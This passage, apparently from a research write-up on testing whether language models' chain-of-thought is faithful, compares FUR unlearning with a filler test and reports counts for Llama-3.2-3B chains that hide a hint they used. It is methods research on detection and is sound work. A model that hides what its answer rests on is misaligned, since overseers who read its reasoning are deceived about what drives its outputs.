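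| FUR with control edits | The direct answer depends on knowledge that the step states | Whether the answer after reasoning does, and what went unstated | weights |

When a model's weights are open, it would make sense to run the filler test before unlearning anything. If the answer changes, the model needed its written reasoning, and inserted mistakes or patches can show which steps it used. If the answer stays the same, FUR can probably test the chain. For the hint-hiding chains of Llama-3.2-3B, the filler test would have set aside 302 of 745 in about half a minute.
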